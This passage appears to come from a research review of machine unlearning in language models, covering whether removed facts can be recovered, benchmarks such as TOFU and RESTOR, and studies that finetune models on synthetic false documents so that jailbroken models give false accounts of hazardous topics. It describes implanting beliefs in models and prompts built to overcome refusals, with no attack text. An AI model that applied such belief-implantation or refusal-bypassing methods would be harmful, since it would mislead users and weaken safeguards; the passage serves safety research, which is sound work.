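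A low recovery rate is harder to interpret than a high one. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not expose the rest. The test is also hard to apply to a skill such as programming, which doesn't divide into independent facts.

### Invented facts may be too easy to remove

The invented birthdays also showed a weakness in using planted facts to study removal. Deeb and Roger finetuned a model on the birthdays in the ordinary way and then unlearned them. The recovery rate was still high with RMU, but it was below 35% with gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, two methods that had failed on facts from pretraining. They suspect that finetuning makes fairly superficial changes that later training can easily reverse, although they tried only one finetuned dataset.

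*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports a similar difference in models that handle images as well as text, where unlearning removed finetuned knowledge faster than pretrained knowledge. The paper also gives a mathematical reason to expect this difference. Restoring the weights from before finetuning removes a finetuned fact and keeps all of the original model's knowledge. No such weights are available for a pretrained fact, and under the paper's assumptions the model must lose something else when that fact is removed.

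This is a problem for TOFU, a 2024 benchmark that helped establish the use of invented data in unlearning research. It contains questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, written by a GPT model, and tests whether a model can forget some of the authors and remember the rest. The researcher knows exactly what the model has learned about these authors, but the model learns it through finetuning, so a method that does well on TOFU may do much worse on knowledge from pretraining.

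### Common facts and related facts

One way around this is to train a small model from scratch on invented data. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained models of 20 to 210 million parameters on 10,000 invented biographies. The biographies of one group of people appeared ten times as often as the others. The researchers then used gradient ascent on questions and answers to make a model forget facts such as where the people in a group worked.

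In the smallest model, the score on these questions fell well below 20% for both the common and the rare group. But when the model had to complete a biography up to the employer's name, it scored about 20 points higher for the common group. A researcher who only asked questions would have wrongly concluded that the model had forgotten both groups equally well. The two measures disagreed more in larger models, which stopped answering the questions but could still complete much of the text. Training models to answer "I don't know" left biography completion at 98% or higher, which clearly shows that this training suppressed the facts without removing them.

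Krishnan and colleagues found a similar effect of frequency in OLMo-7B with real facts, such as the capitals of countries. Facts that were rare in its pretraining data were easier to remove than facts that appeared at least 100 times as often. A removal method tested only on obscure facts may therefore seem more effective than it is.

A fact can also survive in the answer to a related question. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained 31-million-parameter models on artificial tokens instead of English, which gave them full control over every fact. In one dataset, each subject had two properties that always matched, so knowing the first meant knowing the second. The researchers finetuned a model to give the same answer about the first property for every subject, so those answers no longer contained any information about that property.

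Adjusting all the weights almost completely stopped the model from giving the first property, but it kept giving the second. The information was still in the model, and only one way of asking for it had stopped working. LoRA adapters of lower rank removed more of the second property. Similarly, a model might no longer give the year Orrisdene was founded but still give the year the town celebrated its bicentenary. A removal test therefore also needs questions about such related facts.

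### Recovering a fact after overwriting it

In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) studied whether a model retains a true fact after learning a false version of it. They collected 1,051 facts about 50 famous people, of which Llama 3 8B knew about 66%. GPT-4 then wrote 3,000 passages containing false versions of the facts, such as a wrong birthplace for Nelson Mandela. Each false fact appeared about 60 times. Training the model on a version of the passages that also contained correct facts about unrelated subjects lowered its accuracy to 46%.

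The researchers next tried to make the model unlearn the false passages, without showing it any of the true facts. They compared gradient ascent with two other methods. One, KL, pushes the model's predictions on the passages as far as possible from those it made before unlearning. The other, negative preference optimisation (NPO), minimises the average over tokens of

(2/*β*) log(1 + (*P*(now) / *P*(before))^*β*),

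where *P* is the probability of a token in the false passages and *β* is a constant. As *P*(now) approaches zero, this expression levels off and training pushes less hard. Gradient ascent has no such brake.

For facts that the original model had answered correctly and the retrained model had not, the results were:

| Method | Gave the true answer again | Gave a different wrong answer | Kept the false answer |
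|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73.4% | 20.2% | 6.4% |
| KL | 39.2% | 49.7% | 11.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 21.3% | 66.3% | 12.4% |

All three methods removed most of the false answers, so they would have scored similarly on a test that checked only for those. NPO also restored overall accuracy to 63%, close to its original level. The unlearning data contained none of the true answers, so the model must have retained the true facts while it was giving false ones.

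Rezaei and colleagues made recovery easier than it might otherwise be by using LoRA with a similar configuration for both the false training and the unlearning. Recovery failed in a harder case, where they replaced names in unrelated Wikipedia passages with the names of five of the people. Accuracy on those people fell from 67% to 31%, and no method raised it by more than two points. The true facts may have been gone, or these methods may have been unable to recover them.

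### Two attempts to overwrite dangerous knowledge

SDF can be used to overwrite dangerous knowledge, so that a model gives a false account if a user gets past its refusals. Wang and colleagues tested this by training Claude 3.5 Haiku on false accounts of four hazardous topics. One of these accounts used harmless kitchen ingredients. The models still refused direct requests, but when given a long prompt designed to overcome their refusals, they almost always gave the false account.

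They also tried an automated way of overcoming refusals. It worked on the finetuned models, which gave the false account every time, but not on the original Haiku. A standard safety score also fell from 0.96 to 0.90, so the training may have weakened the refusals slightly. The models' general abilities changed little, and two models trained on false accounts of chemical topics did no worse on college chemistry questions.

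O'Brien and colleagues tried something similar on a much larger scale and found no clear benefit. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite 24,453 biology papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice, and the other changed the text radically and repeatedly referred to school-level cell biology. They mixed these documents into the final stage of training for their filtered models. When they later trained the models on the real papers, multiple-choice scores rose slightly more slowly than with filtering alone. In other tests, the false documents were no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores.

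O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents were too incoherent to implant a belief. Claude rewrote each paper separately, replacing names and numbers and sometimes inventing words, without the shared universe context that had mattered in *Believe It or Not*. Two papers could therefore contain different falsehoods about the same organism. SDF also usually needs thousands of documents per claim, but a falsehood in one rewritten paper might never appear in another. This is a good explanation for the lack of benefit, but it doesn't explain why scores rose.

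The researchers also suggest that text full of biology made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the questions. This is plausible, since models trained on FictionalQA improved almost as much on events they had never read about. But shortcuts should matter most in multiple-choice tests, and the false documents showed signs of a benefit only in those tests. Showing the models the options without the questions, before and after this training, would test the explanation more directly.

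The documents may also have taught the models some true biology. For the version with subtle errors, Claude had instructions to preserve common knowledge. The filter had removed papers of this kind altogether, so the rewritten papers may have restored some useful background.

The two studies also started from different baselines. Wang and colleagues began with an unfiltered model and counted how often it gave the false account. O'Brien and colleagues began with models that already scored near chance, and counted correct answers. Those models had little true knowledge to overwrite and little room to score lower. Even a firmly implanted falsehood would lower a multiple-choice score only if it made the model less likely to choose the right option. The results therefore don't contradict each other. A fairer comparison would give the same coherent false accounts to a filtered and an unfiltered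 model, and count true, false and other answers separately.

Wang and colleagues did not test whether further finetuning would bring back the true accounts, but other experiments suggest that it might. Deeb and Roger tested training on wrong answers, among other methods, and retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts from pretraining. But they trained the model on every wrong option for each question, so it never learned one consistent falsehood. In RESTOR, the false facts were consistent and most of the true ones still came back, though each false fact had appeared only about 60 times. An SDF model trained on tens of thousands of documents per claim might be harder to reverse. Testing this with Deeb and Roger's method would take hundreds of independent false facts, far more than Wang and colleagues' four topics.
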